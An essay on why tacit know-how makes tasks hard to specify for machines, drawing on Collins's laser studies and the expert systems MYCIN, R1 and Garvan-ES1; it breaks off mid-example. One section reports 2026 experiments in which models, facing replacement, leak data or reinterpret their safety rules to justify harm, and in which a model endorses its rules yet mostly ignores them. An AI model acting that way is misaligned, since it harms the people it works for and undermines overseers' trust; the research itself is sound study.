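# Why tasks for AI agents are hard to specify when the know-how is tacit

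## What tacit know-how is and how people have tried to pass it to machines

Tacit know-how is knowledge that a skilled person uses to do a job but does not, or cannot, put into words. It becomes a practical problem when someone wants a machine to do the job, because the machine needs a specification of what its owner wants, such as written instructions, rules, a formula that scores its behaviour, or a set of tests. A specification based on what skilled people say will lack whatever they left unsaid. Programmers ran into this problem in the 1970s, when they tried to turn the judgement of doctors and chemists into rules, and people who give work to language models run into it now.

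### The TEA laser

A classic study of the problem, *The TEA Set* by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), is about physicists trying to copy a laser that other physicists had built. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got above about half that pressure. It soon became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one of the simpler TEA lasers could build another in a few days. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had one or were trying to make one, and Collins described how they went about learning.

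None of the people he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a laser running, through visits, telephone calls or having a staff member work there for a time. People told him of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both failed. Another British group, which came to the field later, built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work. They could not tell why, and they gave up.

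Visits to laboratories often supplied a detail that nobody had thought to write down. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), describes a physicist, Bob Harrison, who knew that the leads joining the capacitors to the top electrodes had to be "short". He made them what he thought was short, and the laser failed. People with working lasers meant something stricter by the word, and to make the leads short enough Harrison had to hang the heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame above the bench. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen such a frame. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead too long. Physicists later worked out that the critical factor was the lead's inductance (its opposition to a sudden change of current), and they put the limit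 on its length at 8 inches.

The electrodes caused the opposite problem. One source laboratory supplied equations for their shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. One laboratory found this machining impossible. But another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations didn't show how little the precision mattered. Collins estimated that the laboratories might have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

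This story may prove less about the limits of words than it seems to. The university laboratories saw each other as competitors and deliberately withheld some information. One scientist told Collins that he had always told the truth but not the whole truth. The early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. The sample was also small, with seven laboratories and one device, and Collins himself thought the field unusually well suited to his argument. In the 2021 interview he said that nobody could make the laser work without having spent time in a laboratory that had one. The evidence supports the weaker claim in the 1974 paper, which counts telephone calls as well as visits and allows that someone might in principle manage from print. Still, the paper also mentions an American laboratory that had decided to follow an unusually full article, with scale drawings and manufacturers'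 part numbers. Its staff began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

A later case had a similar result. For about twenty years, a group in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for an extraordinarily long time, as measured by a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million. Collins (2001) reports in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million until a Glasgow team exchanged visits with the Russians and, during a further visit in June 1999, passed 100 million. One difference was that the Glasgow team had been hanging its crystals on steel piano wire, while the Russian visitor brought fine Chinese silk thread. A member of the Glasgow team then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

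### Three reasons for leaving something unsaid

The general claim behind such cases belongs to Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face. People can pick out a face they know among a million and usually cannot tell how they do it. (Collins had never heard of Polanyi when he wrote up the laser study. A referee told him that tacit knowledge was his subject.)

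Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that the word "can" makes Polanyi's sentence ambiguous. It might mean that people cannot tell everything at one time, or that they could never tell some of it. These are very different situations for anyone who has to write instructions. In his later work, Collins sorts tacit knowledge into three kinds (relational, somatic and collective) according to what keeps people from saying it.

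Relational tacit knowledge is what a person could tell but does not. They may want to keep it secret, find it too much work to write everything down, or misjudge what the listener already knows. For example, a host may give a guest perfect directions to the house but forget to mention that the doorbell is broken, though this would be easy to explain. Collins judged in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that much of what the laser builders had passed on by personal contact was of this kind. It is also the only kind of tacit knowledge that someone can recover by asking the right question.

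Even there, asking can fail. In the early days, some builders got short leads by copying a working design, without knowing that the length mattered, so no interviewer could have learned it from them. Collins calls this unrecognised knowledge and classes it as relational, because anyone could state it once science had found the variable. Thornton objects that it is hard to see who knew anything here, since the builders were copying and not responding to the length at all. He seems right that "knowledge" is the wrong word. But his point makes the specification writer's problem harder, because the missing item was in the apparatus and in nobody's head. Only someone who watched or measured the work could have found it.

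Somatic tacit knowledge sits in the body and brain. The stock example is balancing on a bicycle. Polanyi gave a rule for it: a rider tipping over at an angle α should steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. The curve is therefore gentler at higher speeds and tighter at larger leans. No rider uses the rule, because nobody can calculate fast enough, but a machine could. Similarly, Collins typed his book without looking at the keys but could not write out from memory where the letters were. Asking skilled people how they do it is little use, since they have no access to the answer. Scientists can still uncover this knowledge by measurement, and engineers can often build a machine that does the job in another way, so Collins does not regard it as a deep obstacle to automation.

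Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people learn it by taking part. One example is knowing how to ride a bicycle through traffic, as opposed to just staying upright. The rider has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and what works in Amsterdam won't work in Delhi. Written rules are not enough, because applying each rule requires further rules. For example, how close is too close under the rule "do not walk too close to others in the street" depends on the street, the crowd and the country, and a list of all the circumstances would never end. Collins holds that nobody will be able to make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future, though he adds that a scientific explanation of social life might one day change that.

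This is the most disputed part of his scheme. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Turner accepts that such abilities are social but denies that they belong to a group. He argues that an account of how people acquire their abilities socially can explain everything that collective tacit knowledge was meant to explain. Some of Collins's examples also look weaker now. In 2010 he wrote that no machine could make the social judgements of a typist who must decide which errors in a manuscript to correct and which to reproduce. Language models now make such judgements routinely, though nobody wrote out the rules for them. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) focus instead on spoken conversation. They describe gravitational wave physicists who chose to ignore a fringe paper, largely because of tacit knowledge built up in conversation within closed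 groups of experts. If this is where people and models differ, the difference depends at least partly on what gets written down.

Real jobs mix all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable remains collective knowledge. So one has to ask which kind of knowledge is involved for each thing the instructions left out, rather than for baking as a whole.

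### Expert systems and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

The first people to make a profession of getting tacit know-how out of specialists built expert systems. An expert system is a program that does a specialist's task by applying explicit if-then rules, taken from specialists, to the facts of a case. The part of the program that applies the rules is called the inference engine.

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Edward Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a system for interpreting breathing tests that Feigenbaum's group at Stanford was then developing with a medical centre in San Francisco. Its facts are measurements of air flow and lung volume, plus details from the patient's record such as age and smoking history. One of its 55 rules has four conditions: at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in the diffusion of gas, a total lung capacity at or above 110%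 of the predicted figure, and an excess of at least 10 points in the share of air that stays in the lungs after breathing out. If all four hold, the program records strong evidence, with a weight of 0.9, that the obstruction is emphysema. The inference engine works backwards from a possible conclusion, looking for rules that would support it and checking their conditions against the patient's data or against what other rules have established.

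No textbook contained these rules. Knowledge engineers, who question a specialist and turn the answers into rules, worked them out with a lung physiologist from 100 cases chosen to cover the range of disease. They wrote down each new piece of knowledge as a rule, ran the program on more cases and showed the physiologist the results. Wrong diagnoses sometimes surprised him and sometimes frustrated him, because they followed logically from rules he had supplied. On 150 new cases, PUFF's interpretations then matched those of experts about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the test required.

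All this took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than ten weeks of work by the engineers, which seems modest for a step that Feigenbaum called the bottleneck of the field. But the engineers took their inference engine from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for infectious diseases, and removed its rules, so nearly everything new in PUFF was knowledge. Feigenbaum had concluded from a decade of such projects that a program's performance comes mainly from the specialist's knowledge it contains and only secondarily from its method of inference. Engineers could reuse an engine in another field, but they had to get the knowledge for that field from a specialist who, in Feigenbaum's words, "knows more than he is aware of knowing". Researchers later measured what surgeons omit when they describe an operation and found that they leave out a good deal.

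That phrase is close to Polanyi's, but Feigenbaum drew a more hopeful conclusion from it. He thought a patient second party could uncover the private knowledge if the expert worked through many specific problems instead of talking in general terms. PUFF's success supports his view for one sort of task. An instrument had turned the patient's breath into numbers before the physiologist or the program saw it, so the task needed little skill of hand or eye. That success is weak evidence about jobs in which the expert has to feel when something is right or sense what colleagues will tolerate.

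### How a task reaches a machine today

Feigenbaum also described a scale of ways to instruct a computer. At one end, the user tells it exactly how to proceed, step by step. At the other, where Feigenbaum hoped the work would lead, the user states what he wants, perhaps in English, with some vagueness and even some error, and the program uses its knowledge of his world to fill in the rest. Much current work is near that second end, and people now have several ways to convey what they want.

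People can write instructions for an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. They can supply demonstrations, which are records of a person doing the task that a program learns to imitate. They can write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and train a program to maximise the score. If nobody can write the formula, they can use a reward model or a rubric instead. A reward model is a model trained to score behaviour, usually from human judgements. A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade the work.

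These methods lose different things. A rubric includes only what its author managed to put into words, while a demonstration can also pass on habits the demonstrator never noticed, as with the short leads in the copied lasers. It can pass on useless habits just as easily.

So the fix for a failed specification depends on whether the missing part was forgotten, hard to put into words, or impossible to put into words. If someone forgot it, asking a better question may be enough. If it was hard to put into words, someone may have to watch, record or measure the work. If it was impossible, rewriting the instructions will not help, and either the machine learns it some other way or a person keeps doing that part of the job.

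## MYCIN: medical rules without the reasons behind them

PUFF's inference engine came from MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe wrote with a group of physicians and computer scientists for his doctorate at Stanford in the early 1970s. MYCIN advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for bacterial blood infections and meningitis. In a blind evaluation, specialists rated its prescriptions as highly as those of their colleagues. But its rules recorded what physicians concluded and very little about why, which caused problems when people tried to use the rules for new purposes.

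### What the program did

A MYCIN consultation was a typed conversation that the program controlled. John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) describes how MYCIN prompted the doctor for basic facts about the patient, then for suspected organisms, sites of infection, symptoms and laboratory results. The doctor answered in single words or standard phrases, and MYCIN recommended a course of antibiotics.

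One of its rules, which William Clancey (1981) reprints in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, concerns alcoholic patients. In plain English it runs roughly as follows. If

1. the patient has meningitis that needs treatment,
2. the evidence about the organism is only circumstantial,
3. the meningitis is bacterial,
4. the patient is over 17, and
5. the patient is an alcoholic,

then the cause may be the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (weight 0.3) or *E. coli* (weight 0.2). The weights express strength of evidence, as in PUFF. To find out which organisms the drugs had to cover, MYCIN tried every rule of this sort and checked the conditions in order, putting a question to the doctor when it needed a fact.

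The doctor could also type WHY. In one transcript, MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection, and the user types WHY three times. The program first prints a rule linking this condition to suppression of the immune system, then one linking suppression to treatment with corticosteroids, and finally one that treats corticosteroids as evidence of *E. coli* and two other bacteria. McCarthy counted this feature among MYCIN's main innovations because it let the doctor decide whether to accept the advice.

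### The blinded evaluation

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested MYCIN on ten cases of meningitis. For each case they collected ten prescriptions: the treatment doctors at a county hospital had given, MYCIN's recommendation, and those of a medical student and seven Stanford physicians, five of whom were faculty specialists. They put the prescriptions into a standard format, shuffled them and sent them with a summary of each case to eight specialists at other institutions, all of whom had published on treating meningitis. These evaluators made their own recommendations and judged the ten prescriptions.

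The evaluators found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty specialists. *Case Study*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists scores of 60% for a postdoctoral fellow, 45% for a resident and 30% for the student. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism and limited the number of drugs it prescribed.

With eight evaluators and ten cases, each prescriber received 80 verdicts, so MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two verdicts. That lead is too small to show that MYCIN was better, but it supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good. The specialists also disagreed widely with one another. Even the best-rated one failed to satisfy the evaluators more than a third of the time, and without the blinding it would have been easy to blame such disagreement on the computer.

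However, all ten cases came from the field the rules covered, and every prescriber worked from a written summary. Somebody else had already examined the patient and decided that the question was about antibiotics. MYCIN never went into routine use. When McCarthy asked experts whether doctors should be able to buy it, some thought it would be fine if someone kept it up to date. Others said it was nowhere near usable because it could not detect when a case was beyond its limits.

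### The cholera patient

McCarthy gave an example of those limits. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before the two weeks were up.

Cholera kills by draining the body of water and salts through diarrhoea, so the urgent treatment is to replace them. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules surely knew this, but they had little reason to mention it because the rules were about which drugs to use against which organisms.

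McCarthy listed the kinds of things that MYCIN could hold information about: bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. Illness and death were not on the list. The program collected facts about the current patient but had no way to compare one patient with another. To write a rule that a treatment is useless if the patient dies before it works, someone would first have had to add death to the program's vocabulary.

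McCarthy called such programs "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually fail to recognise their own limits. The second fault is more dangerous here. Scientists came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished, and if a doctor typed in the name of the bacterium that causes it, the program replied "unrecognized response", so the doctor at least knew it could not help. When the doctor entered the cholera bacterium, MYCIN accepted the name and gave confident advice, although it had no information about the disease.

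The example is a little unfair, because Shortliffe's group had built MYCIN for blood infections and meningitis, and cholera is a gut infection. McCarthy also expected a physician to know to treat the diarrhoea and to look elsewhere for how to do it. He thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some. That was a fair condition for a program that only advised doctors, but it wouldn't be for one that acted on its own advice.

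### GUIDON and the tetracycline rule

Clancey, who worked on MYCIN, found another gap when he built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. The rules came from experts and performed well, so they looked like good teaching material. He expected routine engineering and was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. A student who asks why steroids point to *E. coli* needs to hear that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria normally found in the body can cause an infection. MYCIN could only print the rule, and its knowledge base didn't even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

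Clancey found that the five conditions in the alcoholic rule served different purposes. The first three set the context and order of the diagnosis. The program established that the patient had meningitis, then that it was bacterial, and only then looked for particular bacteria. The age condition is there because people assume that a child is not an alcoholic, so the program need not ask. Only the last condition, alcoholism, is medical evidence about the organism, and the rule does not include the reason. Alcoholics may breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry bacteria into the lungs, and their resistance to infection is low. The people who wrote the rule had seen no need to record any of this.

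His simplest example is a rule against giving tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. The rule omits the reasons, which are that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and that people do not want black teeth.

The omission does no harm in ordinary cases, but it matters when a child has an infection that may be fatal and needs tetracycline. As Clancey pointed out, a doctor who knows the reason for the rule can see that the infection might kill the child and the drug will not, and so can choose to break the rule. A program that has only the rule cannot make this comparison. The rule would have the same wording if tetracycline stopped children's hearts, in which case breaking it would be a terrible mistake.

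Extending the rule raises the same difficulty. It should also cover a new drug that blackens children's teeth, but a program can't work that out from an age limit and the name of one antibiotic. Clancey described a real case in which a rule's conditions stopped working. Patients in the San Francisco Bay Area developed a form of meningitis caused by the fungus coccidioides, though they had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally caught it. Freak winds had carried the fungus to them. Travel mattered only as a sign of contact with the fungus, and a doctor who understands this can drop the travel requirement when the wind has brought the fungus to the patient.

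When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or they came up with a rationale slowly and tentatively. So the knowledge engineers often could not have learned the reasons just by asking. The reasoning that leads from tetracycline to the prohibition is the same for every child, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through it. Some MYCIN rules carried a written justification and a journal reference, but these were notes for human readers, and the program did not use them in its reasoning.

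Much of what was missing was relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's terms, since people could state it once someone had put in the work. Clancey went on to reorganise MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN. It represented separately how diseases are related and what strategy to follow, such as considering common causes before unusual ones. This took many hours of consultation with the original rule authors to unravel what they had meant. (People other than those authors also found the rules hard to modify, a problem that builders of larger rule bases would meet again.)

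Clancey did not conclude that MYCIN should have reasoned everything out from causes. Nobody can directly confirm most of the steps by which a bacterium reaches the brain, and a doctor who derived each diagnosis from first principles would be very slow. Explanations also have no natural end. A full explanation of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Where to stop depends on what the listener already knows. Most people are satisfied to hear that the drug discolours teeth, because they already know why that is bad.

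### Cyc

Programs of that time had to be given common-sense facts explicitly. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write these facts down by hand in a logical language, including ones so obvious that no reference book states them, such as that dead people stay dead. He thought expert systems were brittle because they had nothing to fall back on. When people meet a situation their training did not cover, they use more general knowledge or compare it with something familiar, but a program with a few hundred specialised rules can do neither. He hoped Cyc would eventually contain enough to learn the rest by reading.

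Lenat worked on Cyc until his death in 2023, and over those decades his staff entered millions of statements. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for some specialised tasks, but it never became able to acquire most of its knowledge by reading, and it did not become the common-sense foundation for other programs that Lenat had wanted. His diagnosis was reasonable and fits the cholera case well, but entering the knowledge by hand turned out to be a poor way to supply it.

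### What language models still lack

Language models learned much of this knowledge from text, without anyone entering it as rules. A current model can explain that a cholera patient needs fluids urgently and why young children should not normally take tetracycline. MYCIN's problem has largely gone away for knowledge that many people have written down.

An agent needs more than general medical knowledge to know why a particular person gave an instruction. Suppose a clinic tells its booking agent not to give new patients appointments on Fridays. If the reason is that the interpreter is away, the agent could still book a patient who speaks the local language. If the reason is that the laboratory closes early, it could book only new patients who need no tests.

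OpenAI addressed the general problem in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The revision groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document and is exploring new training methods to help them learn these values and follow the document's principles. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context as evidence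 of what people intend. This context might sometimes supply a reason that nobody stated.

A model that guesses at people's reasons can guess wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. Under the Spec, the model should raise the point and leave the decision to the person, for example when a user may regret sending an angry email. On this view, the booking agent should ask about Fridays. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. If he is right, much of the judgement those cases need is still known only to the people who wrote the Spec.

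### Do models generalise better from reasons than from rules?

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether reasons help a model in situations that its training did not cover. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on the same list of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both copies were trained on the same preferences, so the difference came from the reasons in the documents.

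They then compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, one added explanations, and one added detailed sub-rules of about the same total length as the explanations. In the test, the model played a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, for instance by leaking data. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at stopping a model from reinterpreting its own safety rules to justify a harmful act. In one model this happened 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. Here, giving reasons led the model to make fewer excuses for breaking rules, even though the reason for the tetracycline rule can give a doctor grounds to break it.

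Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared examples of good behaviour with examples that also showed the reasoning. They trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passes up an unethical way of reaching its goal. This cut misconduct on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the assistant's ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had the model write these responses with extra instructions, which may have improved the responses in other ways too.

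A much simpler experiment is a reason for caution about why such training works. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, taught a small model to put its answers to mathematics problems in a box and then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each training response began with a statement that the model always boxes its final answer. But a neutral sentence, saying only that the question belonged to a larger set, also raised the figure from 10.3% to 62.5%, and they could not explain why. The statement about always boxing is also closer to a general rule than to a reason, since it does not explain what the box is for.

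Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got more discouraging results. Their models chose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of seven rules or by maximising profit. They trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the charter and profit later favoured different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

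In conversation, the model with the altered training still knew the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before. Unlike MYCIN's physicians, who followed rules they could not justify, this model could endorse its rules and then mostly ignore them.

In another test, the final examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules. Models trained on the charter documents followed the other two more often than models that were not, but still only 53% of the time in one model and 37% in another. The documents mixed rules with motives, so these results are better evidence about how describing behaviour differs from demonstrating it than about how rules differ from reasons. Baines and colleagues also caution that AI companies may train their models differently.

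Explaining principles may not be the only way to produce broadly good behaviour either. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models* reports that OpenAI rewarded measurable traits in realistic scenarios, and results improved on 44 of 53 evaluations.

It seems worthwhile to give a model the reason for a rule and examples of the rule in use, which adds a line or two to an agent's guide. But in all of these experiments, the researchers could already state the reasons. A clinic manager who has kept Fridays free for ten years may be more like Clancey's physicians, who followed their rules every day but struggled to explain why when he asked.

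## R1 and Garvan-ES1: two expert systems built by correcting mistakes

Feigenbaum's engineers improved PUFF by showing its results to the physiologist and writing new rules when he disagreed. The builders of two later expert systems relied on such corrections for years. R1 configured computers for a manufacturer, and Garvan-ES1 added comments to thyroid test reports. In both projects, experts could usually say what was wrong with a particular answer, even though they could not have listed everything they knew. But people kept finding new mistakes for years after the programs went into use.

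### R1's first 750 rules

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, let customers choose from so many options that most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. Somebody had to check that each order was complete and work out where every part would go. The company had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this. In December 1978 the computer scientist John McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, offered to try with if-then rules. His paper *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he built R1 for one model, the VAX-11/780. Digital supported about 400 components for it, and a typical system contained about 90.

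A Digital engineer had already divided the job into subtasks. He explained them to McDermott and gave him two detailed manuals. With these and an occasional telephone call, McDermott wrote a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months. One rule applies when R1 is placing modules in backplanes, the slotted boards that connect them. If the module is an interface for terminals and has no panel space yet, and a suitable backplane has enough free slots, R1 then checks for panel space.

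The prototype configured simple orders correctly but made mistakes on harder ones. McDermott guessed from those mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed and that four or five more months would be enough. His guess "somehow became a commitment" to deliver a program by the end of September 1979. The program had to get at least 75% of orders right and be easy to fix when it got one wrong. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare.

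During those months McDermott gave R1 orders to configure and showed the results to Digital's experts. When an expert found a problem, he and the expert discussed it until they could describe when R1's action was wrong and what it should do instead. McDermott could then usually write several rules, one to correct the mistake and others to cover related matters it had brought to the expert's mind. He came to think that experts could supply this knowledge only when R1's mistakes showed them what was missing.

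By the end of September R1 had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. This surprised McDermott, because the prototype could already configure whole systems. R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

The number of rules is only a rough measure of knowledge, though, so the two-to-one ratio may not be exact. When McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 the following year, they needed only about 500 rules for a program that could do slightly more. About 100 of the old rules had tested for something that never needed testing, and the team removed about 150 more by merging and simplifying. Still, McDermott underestimated how much was missing even though he had the manuals, access to the experts and a working program.

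The experts misjudged it too. They swore they had told him everything relevant to two of the subtasks, so he wrote those parts as fixed procedures instead of rules. They had left things out, and the rewritten version replaced the procedures with about 25 rules.

### R1 in the factory

Digital tested R1 in October and November 1979. Six experts checked its configurations of the 50 most recent orders, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. After every ten orders, McDermott and a Digital engineer fixed the mistakes. R1 made 12 mistakes in total, and ten of them concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. The experts were very impressed. Digital started using R1 in January 1980, and people expected it to soon get at least 90% of orders right.

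Between May and December 1980, the staff who checked R1's work filled in problem forms for about 40% of orders. An engineer found that the causes fell into five groups of roughly equal size: wrong descriptions of components, wrong rules, missing rules, wrong input, and confusion by the person reporting the problem. So R1's rules or data were at fault in about three-fifths of the forms, or about 24% of orders.

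In the validation, R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, which is also 24% if no order had more than one. The match may be a coincidence, because the average order had become more complex and McDermott's team had rewritten the program. But it suggests that fixing a dozen mistakes did little to reduce mistakes in later orders. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

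One complaint, in July 1980, shocked him. R1 added any components missing from an order, which was one of the main reasons for building it, but a manager at the plant said this made R1 less helpful. When the plant received an incomplete order, it assembled whatever it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. About 20% of orders were incomplete.

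If that share was similar during the validation, the six experts had looked at about ten such orders, apparently without objecting. They were checking whether the configurations were correct, not whether they fit the plant's procedure. Knowledge of that procedure was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. Anyone who handled such orders could have explained the procedure, and changing R1 took less than a person-month, but nobody mentioned it until R1 interfered with it.

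Some of an expert system's growth can come from a larger job rather than from missing knowledge. The rewritten program grew from about 500 rules in June 1980 to about 850 in December, but only about 100 of the new rules filled gaps that the problem forms had revealed. The other 250 or so met new demands: handling incomplete orders, following the special requirements of customers who bought many similar systems, and planning where the cabinets would stand in a room.

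Digital, which called the program XCON, then took over its maintenance. Polit reports in *R1 And Beyond* (1985) that the handover took about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Most of the engineers in the new group were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the programming language. By the time Polit wrote, XCON had 2,500 rules, configured every VAX-11 system made in the United States and needed continual changes as new options came out. He called it far superior to the 1980 version but gave no error rate.

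Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. To train enough people for it, the company set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. McDermott wrote that experts, unlike programs, are not finished until they die, and he worried that many of R1's supporters still expected it to become a finished program that made no mistakes.

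### Why Garvan-ES1's rules kept growing

The Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney had a similar experience with a smaller program, Garvan-ES1, which read thyroid test results and added comments to help general practitioners interpret them. It went into routine use in 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year. Its builders developed it while the laboratory was using it, correcting the rules as errors came up, and it eventually had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses.

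By then it was hard to maintain. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) describes how simple, self-contained rules became complicated and confusing, and reprints one as it stood after three years of maintenance.

As a simplified example, suppose a rule links a high level of the thyroid hormone T4 to an overactive thyroid. The pathologist then sees a report on a patient who takes T4 tablets, which can raise the level, so the engineer adds the condition that the patient is not taking T4. The next report is on a pregnant patient, whose total T4 is normally higher, so the engineer adds another condition. Each addition is sensible, but after enough of them, nobody can easily tell which patients the rule covers or how the next change will affect the other rules.

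Compton and Jansen (1990) argued that experts justify why a decision is correct and never report how they reached it. The justification varies with the context in which they are asked for it, and it is accurate and adequate in that context. In their view, difficulties start when an engineer takes it out of context.

In the example, "T4 is high" is a good answer if the question is why the pathologist diagnosed an overactive thyroid rather than a healthy one. If the alternative is that the patient takes tablets, which also raise T4, the pathologist has to point to something else. The pathologist left out the tablets the first time because nobody had raised the possibility, not out of carelessness. A complete answer would have to distinguish the diagnosis from every alternative, and people don't normally explain themselves that way.

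"Never" is a strong word for a conclusion based largely on one program. Clancey's work on MYCIN also suggests that if the engineer had recorded why a high T4 matters, namely that the thyroid may be producing too much, somebody might have foreseen the patient on tablets. But MYCIN's physicians very often could not supply such reasons when asked, which is enough to make a method that works without them attractive.

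### Ripple-down rules

The method that came out of Garvan-ES1 is called ripple-down rules, and it keeps each justification together with the case that prompted it. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, explains the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The program starts with a default rule that applies to every case. In a pathology laboratory this would be the most common result, that nothing is abnormal.
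2. An expert looks at the program's conclusions for real cases and leaves the correct ones alone.
3. If a conclusion is wrong, the expert supplies the right one and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the one that led to the faulty rule.
4. The program adds this as an exception to the faulty rule. It does not change or delete the old rule.
5. The program stores the new case with the new rule, as that rule's "cornerstone case".

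After every addition, the program checks that the stored cases still give the same results as before. The expert doesn't have to know the programming language or understand the other rules, so the knowledge engineer has little to do once the system is running.

Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example from a rebuilt version of Garvan-ES1 that is small enough to work by hand. The diagnoses have numbers, and each rule has the number of the case that led to it. Three rules matter here:

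- Rule 0, the default: diagnosis 0, no thyroid disorder.
- Rule 2, an exception to rule 0: if T3 and FTI are low, diagnosis 32.
- Rule 25, an exception to rule 2: if TSH is high, diagnosis 11.

T3 is another thyroid hormone, FTI is an index of the T4 available to the body, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Case 25 is the only patient so far diagnosed using rule 25. Case 41 comes next.

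| | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|
| T3 | low | low |
| FTI | low | low |
| TSH | high | high |
| Borderline TSH | no entry | high |
| Sick | no | yes |
| Ovulatory | yes | no |
| Correct diagnosis | 11 | 15 |

(The program works with labels such as "high" instead of the raw readings. *Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989), a file of rules that produce such labels, marks TSH as borderline high when the reading is between 6 and 10.)

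For case 41, the program starts with the default diagnosis. T3 and FTI are low, so rule 2 applies and changes the diagnosis to 32. TSH is high, so rule 25 applies and changes it to 11. Rule 25 has no exceptions yet, so the program stops there, but the expert says the diagnosis should be 15.

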